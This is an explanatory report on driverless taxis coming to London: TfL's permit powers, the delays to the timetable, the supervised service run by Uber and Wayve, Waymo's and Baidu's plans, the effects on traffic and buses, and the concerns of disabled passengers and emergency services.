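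The committee wants TfL to issue and withdraw permits and set fleet limits once the full Act takes effect in the second half of 2027. This would probably require changing the Act, which makes national authorities responsible for permits.

The power to withdraw a permit may matter more to London than the power to issue one. At present, TfL has to predict how a service will turn out, and a mistaken approval is hard to undo, so it has a reason to refuse services it might otherwise be willing to try. The first permits last only about 12 to 18 months, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

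On 3 December, the London Assembly also called on Khan and TfL to research using the technology for public transport (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026).

### Where are the guidance and the applications?

In July, TfL was due to publish detailed guidance for operators "shortly". By October it was still drafting the guidance, and the London Assembly Transport Committee reported that TfL had given no timeframe. Wright expected the guidance to cover matters such as how many cars could operate and where, and said the committee's recommendations would inform it.

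Wright reported in mid-October that neither Waymo, Wayve with Uber, nor Freenow with the Chinese company Baidu had formally applied. This seems to conflict with techUK's statement in July that applications were under consideration. Both could be right if techUK was counting informal discussions, or applications for services elsewhere in Britain. Wright's report is later and more specific, so it is the better guide to London.

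No application has come to light since then. Without one, DVSA can't ask for TfL's consent, so TfL can't have formally refused anyone and its six-week period has not begun.

### Why did the timetable slip?

The government promised driverless taxis in London by spring 2026 but missed that target, and TfL did not cause the delay. Companies could not apply for permits until 15 May. Even if DVSA had received a complete application and asked TfL for consent that day, TfL would have had until 25 June to answer.

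Waymo's September target was tight too. *DfT sets out criteria for companies planning fully driverless pilots* (Huseyin, 2026) reported that in mid-April the company was still planning a driverless launch by then. If TfL used its full six weeks, DVSA would have had to ask for consent by 21 July for a service to open on 1 September. That left the government less than ten weeks from the first day of applications to examine the car, the company and the passenger service.

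The Financial Times' anonymous sources blamed TfL's missing guidance. In late August, The Guardian's *London rollout of robotaxis delayed amid lack of guidance for firms* also mentioned the lack of guidance, along with technical problems. TfL was late with the guidance, but a company can legally apply without it, and TfL can't block an application simply by not answering.

A company might still have good reason to wait until it knows what TfL wants before applying, because a refusal would be public and there is no specific right of appeal. The missing guidance could have delayed a company that was otherwise ready, though nobody has publicly shown that any company was.

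The rival explanation is infighting at TfL, technical trouble and City Hall politics, specifically a Green Party power struggle. Kersley based it on two weeks of interviews with current and former TfL insiders, the companies and researchers.

Some independent evidence supports the technical explanation. Uber and Wayve launched with drivers at the wheel, and Waymo still had safety drivers in Tokyo in September, after working there for almost a year and a half. The rules could explain some of this, since neither company could have removed its London drivers without approval. But Waymo's problems with school buses and construction zones in America show that even the most experienced company still had serious faults to fix.

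The claim of infighting rests mainly on Kersley's interviews. Lord and Calderato described TfL's powers differently, which is consistent with an organisation still settling its position but is not evidence of a feud. The political explanation is also hard for outsiders to test. A Green politician led the inquiry, and in August Russell said the committee would not expect TfL to consent to fully driverless operation yet. But Labour's Elly Baker also had doubts, and told the operators that they were asking London to "take a big gamble".

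The inquiry may have caused part of the delay. TfL's guidance was due in July, but the committee whose recommendations were to inform it didn't report until October. Waiting for the report would explain about three months of the delay, although TfL has not given this as the reason.

The people blaming each other for the missed dates also had something to gain. The companies and ministers would look better if TfL were responsible, while TfL insiders had reason to blame the technology. The public record best supports a simpler account, in which the government opened applications late, TfL was late with its guidance, and the companies did not apply. It doesn't show which of these mattered most to Waymo.

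### What does the public think?

British people were sceptical before the first robotaxis arrived. In a YouGov poll in October 2025, 79% said they trusted driverless taxis "not very much" or "not at all", and 59% said they would not feel comfortable riding in one under any circumstances.

In a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners, conducted for the Transport Committee between 12 and 19 June 2026, 42% opposed the use of self-driving passenger vehicles in London and 29% supported it (London Assembly, *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs*, 2026). The 13-point gap has a margin of error of about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The remaining 29% took neither side, so opinion could still change.

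The most common worry was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies (48%), followed by road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%). Only 17% trusted the companies a great deal or a fair amount with personal data.

The first poll asked people across Britain about trust and comfort, while the second asked Londoners about support, so comparing them does not show a trend. Both polls asked about a service that hardly anyone in Britain had used.

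TfL has to give written reasons for a refusal, and unpopularity alone would probably be a weak reason if a company challenged the refusal in court. But Khan, the elected mayor and chair of TfL's board, will find it easier to say no, or to insist on a very small service, while more Londoners oppose the cars than support them.

The operators expect people to become more comfortable as they get used to the cars. Russell, the committee's chair, felt "reassured" after a 15-minute ride in a Wayve car and called the trip "really quite dull". But a few weeks later, Russell still thought it too early for TfL to consent, because of unanswered questions about passengers' safety.

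Surveys of people who chose to ride would exaggerate the effect, because the most nervous people avoid riding. A better test would survey the same Londoners before and after their first ride, and include some who would not have booked one. No British study appears to have done this yet.

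## How did Uber and Wayve come to carry passengers in London first?

Uber and Wayve opened London's first robotaxi service on 3 September 2026 by keeping a licensed minicab driver at the wheel of every car, which let them operate under London's existing private hire rules without an APS permit. Waymo could probably have done something similar but has chosen to wait until it can offer a service with no driver. Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, had been testing in the city for eight years by then, but there is no public record of it running cars without a safety driver.

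### What passengers get

When Uber customers request an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort, the app may offer them one of Wayve's self-driving electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es. They can switch to an ordinary car before it arrives, but they can't specifically request a self-driving one. According to Wayve (2026), the cars serve all of London except the airports. Passengers unlock the doors with the app, and a screen inside shows the car's planned path. Fares are the same as for any other Uber, though the app doesn't prompt passengers for a tip (Newsday, 2026).

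CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) put the fleet at 15 cars in launch week. That appears to be the most TfL has allowed, since the chair of the London Assembly's Transport Committee described an approval for "up to 15 vehicles on a trial basis for a year" in *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, would say only that there were fewer than 20.

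More than 140,000 Londoners had signed up to improve their chances of getting one of the 15 cars, according to Uber (2026). If each car made 15 trips a day, giving each of those people one ride would take about 20 months.

Popa explained that the driver must stay in the driver's seat, be ready to take over and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. A Bloomberg journalist who took a ride in launch week found the driver's hands still hovering over the steering wheel.

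### The private hire route

A minicab journey in London needs three licences from TfL: one for the company that takes the booking, one for the driver and one for the car. James (2026), in *Wayve and Uber receive private hire vehicle licences from Transport for London*, calls this the "triple-lock". Uber already had the first licence and thousands of drivers on its app had the second, so only Wayve's cars still needed a licence.

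TfL's experts examined Wayve's changes to the Fords, including six added cameras, and found that "they do not compromise passenger safety", according to Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences* (2026). Wayve announced the licences on 5 August, and the public service opened four weeks later. TfL had to decide whether a modified Ford was fit to be a minicab, which is much easier than deciding whether the software can drive safely by itself. Government testers would have to answer that second question before a driverless service could start.

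The private hire route was quick, but Uber and Wayve will need the same approvals as Waymo to remove the drivers. Maredia said at the launch that the approval process was "still playing out" and that it wasn't clear how long it would take.

Popa wrote that the cars had a driver for legal reasons, not technical ones. The law does require somebody to be in the car, but Wayve hasn't shown that the cars could drive without a driver if the law allowed it.

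In June 2025, Uber and Wayve were aiming to start a pilot in spring 2026, and a Wayve spokesperson expected it to begin in central London and spread outwards, according to TechSpot's *Uber sets its eyes on Spring 2025 for first-ever robotaxi service* (the year in the headline is wrong). The service started a few months late but covered almost all of London from the first day.

### Could Waymo have done the same?

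Waymo could probably have done the same, but it would have needed a licensed operator, safety drivers with private hire licences, and cars that could pass TfL's inspection. Its fleet partner, Moove, already has experience in London's private hire trade. Uber could have been a partner too. *Uber's London Robotaxi Waitlist Signals a Bigger Autonomous Ride-Hailing Push* (Curry, 2026) notes that Uber offers rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's left-hand-drive Jaguars might have been harder to license than Wayve's Fords, but Waymo hasn't said that it asked to license them.

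Waymo has said it will seek an APS permit, but it doesn't appear to have explained why it passed over the private hire route.

The most likely explanation is that Waymo had little to gain from carrying passengers with safety drivers. A robotaxi with a safety driver costs at least as much to run as an ordinary minicab, because the company has to pay for the driver and a lot of extra equipment. Uber and Wayve may think the expense is worthwhile, since Maredia told Reuters that the launch would "build credibility with consumers as well as with the government" (Sandle (2026), in *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis*). For credibility, Waymo can point to its half a million rides a week in America.

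Timing probably mattered too. In January, Waymo hoped to open to the public in September. Licensing minicabs and their drivers for a few months would have seemed a waste of effort if driverless approval was about to come. It didn't come, and the decision not to run a supervised service now looks worse. With one, Waymo could have spent the autumn learning how Londoners use its cars while TfL observed.

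Waymo does not object in principle to carrying passengers with a safety driver. It did so in San Francisco in 2021, before opening its driverless service there.

### One network that learns to drive

Wayve calls its approach AV2.0. A single neural network takes in the car's sensor data and determines how the car should move. It learns from large amounts of recorded driving, much as a language model learns to write from large amounts of text.

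In the earlier example, a van blocks one side of the street while a cyclist approaches. Wayve's network should learn to slow down if its training data contain enough drivers who slowed down for cyclists in gaps like this one. Wayve's engineers don't have to divide the job into forecasting, planning and checking, as Waymo's do, or write a rule about who gives way.

Wayve's system also works without a detailed map made in advance. It still needs directions to the destination, but it detects the kerbs and lanes as it drives.

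James repeated Wayve's claim that its approach moves beyond older systems based on detailed maps, hand-coded rules and restricted areas. The claim is fair about Waymo's maps and service areas, but it overstates the difference in software, because Waymo's forecasts and plans also come from large models trained on driving data. Waymo has kept the map, the lidar, an explicit list of nearby objects and the separate safety check.

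| | Wayve's London Fords | Waymo's London Jaguars |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 6 | 29 |
| Radar | Yes | Yes |
| Lidar | None reported | Yes |
| Detailed map made in advance | No | Yes |
| Where they drive | All of London except airports, with passengers | 19 boroughs and the City of London, without passengers |
| Company's driverless record | None reported | 271 million miles in the US by June 2026 |

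The difference in area is less impressive than it looks, because a supervised car can go anywhere if its driver takes over on streets the software can't handle. A driverless Wayve service might have to start in a much smaller area, and Wayve has told the London Assembly that it would begin in selected boroughs.

### Which is cheaper?

Wayve should have lower costs than Waymo. Its cars have fewer sensors, and it doesn't have to map each city or keep the maps up to date. It also doesn't run its own taxis. According to DM News' *Wayve secures $1.5bn to scale global autonomy platform*, it licenses its software to carmakers and leaves the fleets to partners such as Uber. If Nissan and Stellantis put Wayve's software in cars they sell to the public, those sales could help pay for developing robotaxis.

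Waymo pays for much more of this itself, but its newest system needs far fewer cameras, and the company can spread the cost of a map over every trip its cars make in a city. In a busy place like central London, the map might add very little to the cost of each ride.

Wayve may also need more equipment once the safety drivers leave. It says its software can work with different sets of sensors, and its next robotaxis will be Nissan Leafs built around Nvidia's Drive Hyperion system, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Wayve launch first supervised autonomous passenger rides in London*. The standard Hyperion design includes a lidar. If Wayve's driverless cars have one, Wayve will lose some of its cost advantage.

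For now, neither company is saving money on drivers in London. A Wayve ride costs the passenger the same as any other Uber, so the companies must be paying for the extra equipment themselves.

### Which can move to a new city faster?

Wayve's main evidence is the number of places it has driven. In 2025 it aimed to demonstrate its system in 500 cities by the end of the year. It reached 90 in the first 90 days, which TechSpot considered well behind schedule. By August 2026 Wayve claimed to have driven in more than 500 cities across Europe, Asia and North America.

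A company that had to map every street first could not have visited 500 cities so quickly. This fits research on smaller models, which often drive tolerably in a new place and improve with a little local data. But each visit was a demonstration with a person at the wheel, and a system that needed help every five miles could have made as many. The total doesn't show how often the person had to take over, how hard the streets were or how long the car stayed.

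London can't settle the question because Wayve has trained its system there since 2018. Tokyo would be a better test. In September, Uber and Wayve expected to launch there before the end of the year, as part of a plan for 12 international markets. Waymo's driverless service there is due in 2027.

If Wayve does get there first, it will probably use safety drivers again. The slowest part of opening a driverless service may be proving that the car is safe without a safety driver, and Wayve hasn't yet done that anywhere.

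### Which can prove that it's safe?

Waymo is far ahead here, with a long driverless record that outside researchers have examined. Wayve has no comparable record, and its technology first carried paying passengers in London.

Wayve says London is a much harder place to drive. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told CBS News that the city has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as places like San Francisco. eNCA's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* (2026) quotes Kaity Fischer, who runs business development at Wayve, as saying that London has 20 times as much road construction. Neither gave a source for the figures. Even if the figures are right, they don't show that Wayve's cars can handle these conditions.

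Siddartha Khastgir, the safety researcher who gave evidence to the Assembly in June, argued when TfL licensed the cars that nobody can simply assume technology tested elsewhere is ready for London (University of Warwick, *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG*). His argument counts against relying only on Waymo's American record, but it doesn't make up for Wayve's lack of a driverless record.

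A single network is also harder to check than Waymo's design, because engineers can't easily find out why it made a mistake. Wayve has worked on this with LINGO, a research model that uses ordinary language to train and explain driving models. But a model's explanation may not be the real reason for what the car did.

This could matter when the government examines Wayve's safety case, though less when an examiner simply watches how the car behaves.

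### What has happened since the launch?

There is little public evidence of how the service has performed, because most coverage dates from launch week. Licensed drivers were still in the cars at the start of November, and no application to run without them is publicly known.

Khastgir thought the supervised stage's immediate value was the safety evidence it could produce, but fifteen cars won't produce much. If each drove as far as one of Waymo's American cars, the fleet would cover about a million miles in the year that TfL has allowed. London's human drivers would have only about one recorded injury over that distance, so even a year without injuries would prove very little. Simulations of what would have happened if the safety drivers hadn't taken over would be more useful, but Wayve may not have to publish any.

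### Who else is coming?

Baidu, the Chinese technology company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, is probably next in line. It began testing in the north-west London borough of Brent on 28 July with Freenow, a taxi app owned by Uber's American rival Lyft. Telecompaper's *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London* reported that safety operators were on board and that the partners hoped to carry the public from 2027.

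The 2027 target was a delay, since a month earlier Lyft's Jeremy Bird had told the news agency AFP that the service would launch in London later in 2026, with fares "pretty similar" to those of traditional taxis. At the end of October, *Baidu teste ses robotaxis à Londres avant 2027* (Tessier, 2026) still gave 2027 for the driverless commercial launch.

Freenow's British general manager, Danny O'Gorman, said the fleet could include tens of vehicles over the next year or two, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). Lyft would handle bookings and run the service day to day, while Baidu would supply its RT6 cars and technical support.

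Unlike Wayve, Baidu already runs driverless taxis, in several Chinese cities. But earlier in 2026, some of its cars stalled in central China, stranding passengers.

Uber has its own agreement with Baidu for a London pilot. TaxiPoint reported that testing was due to begin in the first half of 2026, but it isn't clear whether it has. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) named both Uber and Lyft in its headline about the July tests, but the announcement came from Freenow. Uber also plans to test in London with Pony.ai, another Chinese company, whose cars it already offers in Zagreb with safety drivers.

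| Companies | Position in London | Latest target |
|---|---|---|
| Uber and Wayve | Paying passengers since 3 September, with a licensed driver | No date for driverless rides |
| Waymo | Self-driving tests since April, without passengers | "As soon as we can" |
| Lyft's Freenow and Baidu | Tests in Brent since 28 July, with safety operators | Public rides in 2027 |
| Uber and Baidu | Pilot announced, start of testing unconfirmed | Testing was due by mid-2026 |
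| Uber and Pony.ai | Planning tests | No date announced |

Uber has three possible suppliers in London and already works with Waymo in America, so it doesn't depend on Wayve's approach working. Wayve has much more at stake, because it has to show carmakers and investors that a cheaper car with no detailed map can eventually drive without anyone watching it.

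## What would driverless taxis do to London's traffic and buses?

A fleet of about 100 driverless taxis would make almost no difference to traffic across London, though it could slow buses on a few busy streets. A fleet of several thousand would probably add traffic, because robotaxis drive a large share of their miles empty and many of their passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train. Nobody appears to have published a model of a robotaxi fleet in London, so the best evidence comes from California.

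### The Mayor's targets

Under the Mayor's transport strategy, people in London should by 2041 make 80% of their trips on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, up from a little under two-thirds now. The strategy also aims to cut traffic by 10% to 15%, or two to three billion of the roughly 20 billion miles that motor vehicles drive in London each year. The London Assembly's *Call for evidence* (2026) included this cut among the ambitions that driverless cars might affect.

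A robotaxi service could set back one target without affecting the other. If somebody takes a robotaxi instead of driving, the 80% figure doesn't change, but traffic can still rise because the robotaxi also has to drive to the pick-up point.

### How much driving does one ride cause?

Suppose a fleet drives a share $e$ of its miles empty. For every mile with a passenger on board, its cars then drive

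$$\frac{1}{1-e}$$

miles in total. Waymo's Californian cars drove about 41% of their miles empty in spring 2026, which works out at 1.69 miles of driving for each mile with a passenger. A five-mile ride therefore puts about 8.5 miles of driving on the road. How much of that is extra depends on what the passenger would have done otherwise.

| What the passenger would have done | Driving without the robotaxi | Driving with it | Extra |
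|---|---|---|---|
| Taken a minicab | 7.5 miles | 8.5 miles | 1.0 mile |
| Driven their own car | 5.0 miles | 8.5 miles | 3.5 miles |
| Taken a bus or the Tube | None, since it runs anyway | 8.5 miles | 8.5 miles |
| Stayed at home | None | 8.5 miles | 8.5 miles |

The minicab row is based on the assumption that London's minicabs run empty as often as New York's ride-hailing cars. If 100 of these rides replaced 40 minicab trips, 20 private car trips and 40 public transport trips, they would add about 450 miles of driving, slightly more than half of all the miles the robotaxis drove. Three-quarters of the increase would come from the 40 rides that replaced public transport.

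Robotaxis can also reduce traffic if people give up their cars for them. Car owners have already paid most of the cost of driving, so they tend to drive even when they could easily travel another way. Without a car, they pay for each ride and may walk or take the bus more often. But with 41% of robotaxi miles driven empty, a household that sells its car reduces traffic only if it cuts its travel by car by more than 41%.

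### Waymo's empty miles

Companies that carry passengers in self-driving cars in California must report their mileage to the state regulator in three parts: waiting for a request or moving to a better position, driving to a pick-up, and carrying a passenger. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which covered 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had a passenger on board for 53.6% of that distance.

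The share was 36% in the first month, rose as the service grew, and levelled off at 55% to 57% from the middle of 2025. By the end of that year, cars drove about 2.8 empty miles per trip, down from 5.1 at the start. Larger fleets shortened the drive to each pick-up, but Abdelhalim found no clear trend in the miles cars drove while waiting for a request.

More recent figures are mixed. Monthly reports compiled by Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxi companies, show that Waymo's cars had passengers on board for 59% of their miles between April and June 2026, but the regulator published only part of the data for those months. Hubbard, writing after the September figures came out, put the share of miles driven empty at nearly half, which would mean almost two miles of driving for each mile with a passenger.

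A London pilot would probably drive a higher share of its miles empty at first, because a small fleet has fewer cars near any given customer. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, completed only about 13,000 trips in California in June 2026, and 57% of its miles were empty, according to Platform Aeronaut. TfL should expect a high share of empty miles in the first months of any service and pay more attention to whether it falls.

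Ride-hailing cars with human drivers also travel empty between customers. Researchers at Hunter College in New York and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo's Californian service with New York's ride-hailing cars. Streetsblog NYC (2026), which has the same parent organisation as Open Plans, reported that Waymo drove 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, against 0.49 for the New York cars. At those rates, replacing the New York cars with Waymo's would increase driving by about 15%. Some of the gap may come from comparing different cities, since New York is denser and its drivers travel shorter distances between customers.

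Robotaxis drive more empty miles when they have fewer places to park. In California they spend about 58% of their empty time parked, but the researchers doubted that the cars would find as much space in New York. If they could park for only 25% of that time, they would drive roughly another 62,000 miles a day. For the fleet of 2,000 cars in the researchers' main example, this would raise the share of miles driven empty from about 41% to 52%. London's kerbs are also crowded, so Waymo would need depots or reserved parking close to its customers.

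Waymo's Ethan Teicher replied that the company's empty running was falling, and that its fleet would be only a small part of New York's ride-hailing traffic. He added that Waymo owns its cars and pays for every empty mile, so it has a good reason to drive fewer of them. But customers want short waits, and the easiest way to provide them is to keep spare cars nearby. Unless those cars can park, shorter waits mean more empty miles.

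### Who would ride?

Studies of ordinary ride-hailing suggest that many driverless taxi passengers would otherwise take public transport. In one Californian study, 9,600 people recorded their trips with an app. According to the San Francisco news site 48 Hills, more than half of their ride-hailing trips either replaced public transport, walking, cycling or a shared car journey, or would not otherwise have been made. Public transport was the most common alternative.

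That study covered cars with human drivers, but passengers have much the same alternatives to a driverless car. The share could be higher in London, where more people can choose a bus or train. Waymo said in April that Londoners had told it they wanted to use the service for nightlife, leisure and airport trips. Many of those trips start or end in places with good public transport.

Waymo presents its service as an addition to the transport network. In its "Vision for London", it says that 59% of its San Francisco riders use public transport "alongside Waymo" and that 36% feel the service has helped them rely less on a personal car. The first figure could describe people who take a Waymo to the station, or people who use buses and Waymos for separate trips. The second reflects riders' impressions rather than measured changes in mileage or car ownership. A more useful survey would ask riders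 how they would have made their last trip without Waymo.

### What happened in San Francisco?

San Francisco has the longest experience of large robotaxi fleets, but its traffic data don't isolate their effect. The county transport authority's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (SFCTA, 2025) found that average speeds on main roads fell by 4% between spring 2024 and spring 2025. In the city centre they fell by 6% in the morning peak and 7% in the evening. Waymo's trips across California increased sevenfold over the same period.

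Traffic was also recovering from the pandemic, so the robotaxis' effect is unclear. Midweek traffic counts rose by 5% between 2023 and 2025 but were still 8% below their 2019 level. To separate the causes, researchers would need to know where and when Waymo's cars drove, and the company keeps most of that information confidential.

The authority used a computer model to estimate what traffic would have been like without Uber and Lyft, and concluded that ride-hailing caused about half of the increase in congestion between 2010 and 2016. In a passage quoted by Streetsblog NYC (2026), it says it is "reasonable to expect" that robotaxis may add to congestion in a similar way as they become more common. This forecast is based on the effect of ride-hailing, not on measurements of Waymo's effect.

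### How would buses fare?

A robotaxi can delay a bus even if it adds few miles of traffic. If it stops in the only traffic lane for 30 seconds to let someone out, and a bus carrying 40 people is waiting behind it, the passengers lose a combined 20 minutes. Minicabs do this too, so the effect depends on whether Waymo's cars stop in better or worse places than minicabs do.

Small delays can also cost TfL money. If a bus takes 60 minutes to complete a round trip and TfL runs one every six minutes, the route needs ten buses. If traffic adds six minutes to the round trip, TfL has to pay for an eleventh bus or make passengers wait longer. Thomas Ableman, TfL's former strategy director, warned the Assembly that unchecked robotaxi numbers could start a vicious circle, in which slower buses lead more people to travel by car (CILT UK, *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase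 delays and congestion*, 2026).

San Francisco's buses were no slower in 2025 than in 2023, even though traffic had increased, and SFCTA thought investment in bus priority might be one reason. Bus lanes and priority at traffic lights would protect London's buses from robotaxis just as they do from other cars.

Waymo argues that its cars would calm other traffic by keeping to the speed limit. That is plausible on open roads, where smoother driving means less sudden braking, but it matters less on a congested high street, where few drivers can reach the limit. Excessive caution is a bigger risk there. The test car that Wolmar cycled past had stopped in a single-lane street, and a bus could not have got round it. A car that breaks down with nobody at the wheel could block the road for much longer.

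### How many cars would it take?

Waymo's American cars each drive about 70,000 miles a year. If its London cars did the same, their share of the city's traffic would be roughly as follows.

| Fleet | Miles a year | Increase in traffic if every mile is extra | Increase if half are extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 million | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 70 million | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 210 million | 1% | 0.5% |
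| 10,000 | 700 million | 3.5% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 2.1 billion | 10% | 5% |

Traffic can change by 1% from year to year for other reasons, so the effect of a fleet of fewer than about 3,000 cars would be hard to detect in citywide figures. A fleet of 30,000 could cancel out much of the planned reduction in traffic.

The effect on traffic would show sooner if the cars stayed in a small area. About 140 cars would add 1% to traffic on streets that carry a twentieth of London's total. Waymo has said it will start in a smaller area, so TfL would learn more from bus times there than from the London average.

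Robotaxis would affect the 80% target less. People make roughly 26 million trips a day in London. If each robotaxi made 20 trips a day with an average of 1.4 passengers, close to Waymo's American figures, about 9,000 cars would be needed to lower the share by one percentage point, even if every passenger would otherwise have used public transport, walked or cycled.

### Outer London and the Oslo approach

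The operators' case is strongest in outer London, where trips between suburbs often involve a long wait or a detour through the centre. Keith Prince, an Assembly member, suggested trials in Havering and Redbridge for this reason (GB News). Waymo says it is developing rewards for public transport users and a route planner that combines its cars with other services. A robotaxi that takes someone three miles to a station could replace a 15-mile drive into town, which would reduce traffic even counting the miles the robotaxi drives empty.

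But companies may have more incentive to operate in central London, where customers are closer together, so cars can earn more and wait less between trips. When Waymo expanded into Californian suburbs, its average ride became longer, but Abdelhalim found that the share of miles driven without passengers hardly changed.

Ableman told the committee he was "not totally convinced" that a fleet of "zero occupancy vehicles" would make London's network more efficient, and worried that the focus on safety had drawn attention away from whether the cars would be useful. He wants TfL to decide where small automated vehicles would help and then hire companies to run them, a similar approach to Oslo's, where the vehicles carry the livery of Ruter, the public transport authority. According to Wright, Ableman thought this could be "utterly transformative" for outer London, and also suggested a shuttle across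 Hammersmith Bridge.

Sharing rides reduces the driving needed per group. If a vehicle carries $n$ separate groups at a time, each mile a group travels takes $1/(n(1-e))$ miles of driving. With three groups on board and 41% of miles empty, that is 0.56 miles, a little over half the driving each group would do in its own car. Tom Bogdanowicz of the London Cycling Campaign also favoured shared shuttles in outer London, according to Open Council Network's machine-written summary.

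Suburbs with poor bus services often have them because few people want to make the same trip at the same time, so shared driverless shuttles would also be hard to fill there. Removing the driver would make a nearly empty shuttle cheaper to run but wouldn't fill it. Waymo's average of 1.4 passengers a trip doesn't suggest much sharing, though its service sells private rides. On 3 December, the London Assembly requested research into a public transport-led model, which could test whether enough people would share in particular suburbs.

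### Caps, zones and road charges

A fleet cap is the simplest way to limit the damage if the forecasts are wrong. London already has one in practice, since TfL approved up to 15 vehicles for Uber and Wayve's supervised service. For driverless taxis, the company would have to write the limit into its application. A cap doesn't control how far each car drives, how much of that distance it drives empty or which streets it uses. Wright reported that the Assembly committee recommended compulsory monitoring of empty miles, and a cap would work best alongside it.

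Zones could direct the cars towards places with poor public transport, or keep them off the busiest bus routes at peak times. Zones can also create empty miles, because a car that is allowed to drop someone at a station but not pick up a passenger there has to drive back empty.

Charging for each mile would deal with the problem more directly. London's congestion charge is £18 a day before discounts, or about 90p a ride for a robotaxi that makes 20 trips. Once a company has paid it, another empty mile in the zone costs nothing. A charge of 30p for each empty mile would come to roughly 80p a ride at Waymo's recent Californian rate of empty running, but the company could halve the bill by halving its empty miles. Sara Lind of Open Plans has urged cities to consider mileage fees and better parking policies for the same reason (Streetsblog NYC).

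TfL already has the legal power to charge for using London's roads, so it would not need a permit condition to do so. Khan promised before the 2024 election not to introduce pay-per-mile charging for drivers, but a charge on empty robotaxis would not cost private motorists anything.

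## What happens to passengers and emergency crews when there is no driver on board?

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to refuse a guide dog, but also nobody to put out a ramp, comfort a passenger who is ill or discuss a road closure with a firefighter. Cameras, software and remote staff do some of this work. This arrangement worked badly in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut left Waymo cars stopped in the road and one of them delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. British rules require companies to plan for such events but don't set a time limit for answering an emergency crew's call.

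| What a driver does besides driving | What a driverless Waymo has instead |
|---|---|
| Finds the passenger and helps them to the car | Directions in the app, a sound from the car, initials on the roof |
| Puts out a ramp, lifts in a wheelchair or bags | Nothing |
| Notices that a passenger is ill or frightened | Cabin cameras and remote staff, if somebody is looking |
| Drives away from an attacker | A call to remote staff, who can't drive the car |
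| Makes way for an ambulance, talks to the police | Sensors, a speaker and a telephone hotline |

### Disabled and older passengers

Every black cab in London must be able to carry a passenger in a wheelchair. Most minicabs can't, but the driver can often fold a wheelchair and lift it into the boot. The London Assembly Transport Committee found that the self-driving cars on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible, and that companies plan to run them with nobody on board to help older or disabled people get in.

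Neither Waymo's Jaguar nor an ordinary minicab can take somebody who has to stay in an electric wheelchair. People who can move to a car seat but can't lift their wheelchair lose the most. They can travel alone in a minicab if the driver helps, but would need a companion in a Waymo.

In *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026), Rensa Gaunt of the campaign group Inclusion London says many disabled people rely on drivers to help them find the taxi safely and carry their luggage. Gaunt fears that help will become harder to get, as it did on the railways when operators cut staff.

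In some American cities, Waymo's app offers a wheelchair-accessible vehicle, but a person drives it. The accessibility features Waymo has listed for London don't include a wheelchair-accessible vehicle, and most are for people with poor sight or hearing. A passenger can make the car play a tune or sound its horn, get step-by-step directions to it, and display their initials on its roof. During the ride, the car can describe what it is doing, such as giving way to a pedestrian.

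The app also warns passengers if they will have to walk more than three minutes to reach the car. They still have to make that walk, whereas a minicab driver can often stop outside the door for a minute. Another setting lets passengers accept a longer ride to avoid crossing a street.

Blind people make the best case for driverless taxis. It is a criminal offence in Britain for a taxi or minicab driver to refuse a guide dog without a medical exemption, yet Waymo says about 60% of guide dog owners report refusals by ride-hailing services. A driverless taxi has no driver to turn them away. Robin Spinks of the Royal National Institute of Blind People, who is blind, rode in a Waymo in Atlanta and called it "a new dawn in mobility".

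Waymo published that account, and Spinks's charity belongs to the company's advisory network, so the account is not independent evidence. But Gaunt, who criticises other aspects of the cars, also called an end to guide-dog refusals "an exciting prospect".

Rua-Mae Williams, who studies disability and technology at Purdue University in Indiana, calls this kind of argument the "disability diversion". Williams thinks companies answer any criticism by saying their product will help disabled people, when the real need is accessible public transport, but accepts that some people will still need a taxi for the first or last part of a journey. Waymo's money wouldn't otherwise pay for lifts at Tube stations, so London could have both robotaxis and more accessible public transport. The criticism will have more force if TfL or ministers start using robotaxis as a reason to do less for buses and trains.

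The artist and programmer Joseph Wilk said that self-driving cars often mistake wheelchairs for bicycles, but gave no figures and wasn't referring specifically to Waymo. This mistake wouldn't necessarily cause a collision, because the sensors would still detect an object in the road, but it could make the car predict the wheelchair's speed or path incorrectly. Government testers could easily check for it.

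Before granting a permit, DVSA must consider what could be learned from the service about carrying older and disabled passengers. It might conclude that a fleet of Jaguars would provide a good deal of information about carrying blind passengers but almost none about carrying people who travel in their wheelchairs. It could still grant the permit, because the law only requires it to consider the question. The Department for Transport is also setting up an advisory panel on accessibility, which will help it write guidance but has no legal powers.

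TfL has also asked for the rules to protect the accessible transport that London already has, according to a written answer from the Mayor quoted in TaxiPoint's *TfL insists autonomous vehicle rules must protect blind and partially sighted passengers*. That would include black cabs, which could become harder to find if robotaxis took much of their business.

### Assault, illness and coercion

Without a driver, passengers face one fewer possible attacker. Waymo says nearly half of British women report safety concerns when travelling alone after dark. That figure covers far more than taxis, so it doesn't measure how many women are afraid of drivers, but some would clearly prefer a car without one.

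Driverless cars would remove both the drivers who might protect passengers and those who might abuse them. If a man forces a girl into a taxi, the driver might notice that she is frightened and refuse the trip or call the police. But some drivers have themselves taken part in the sexual exploitation of children. The government has promised to apply the lessons of a national audit of such abuse to self-driving services as well as taxis.

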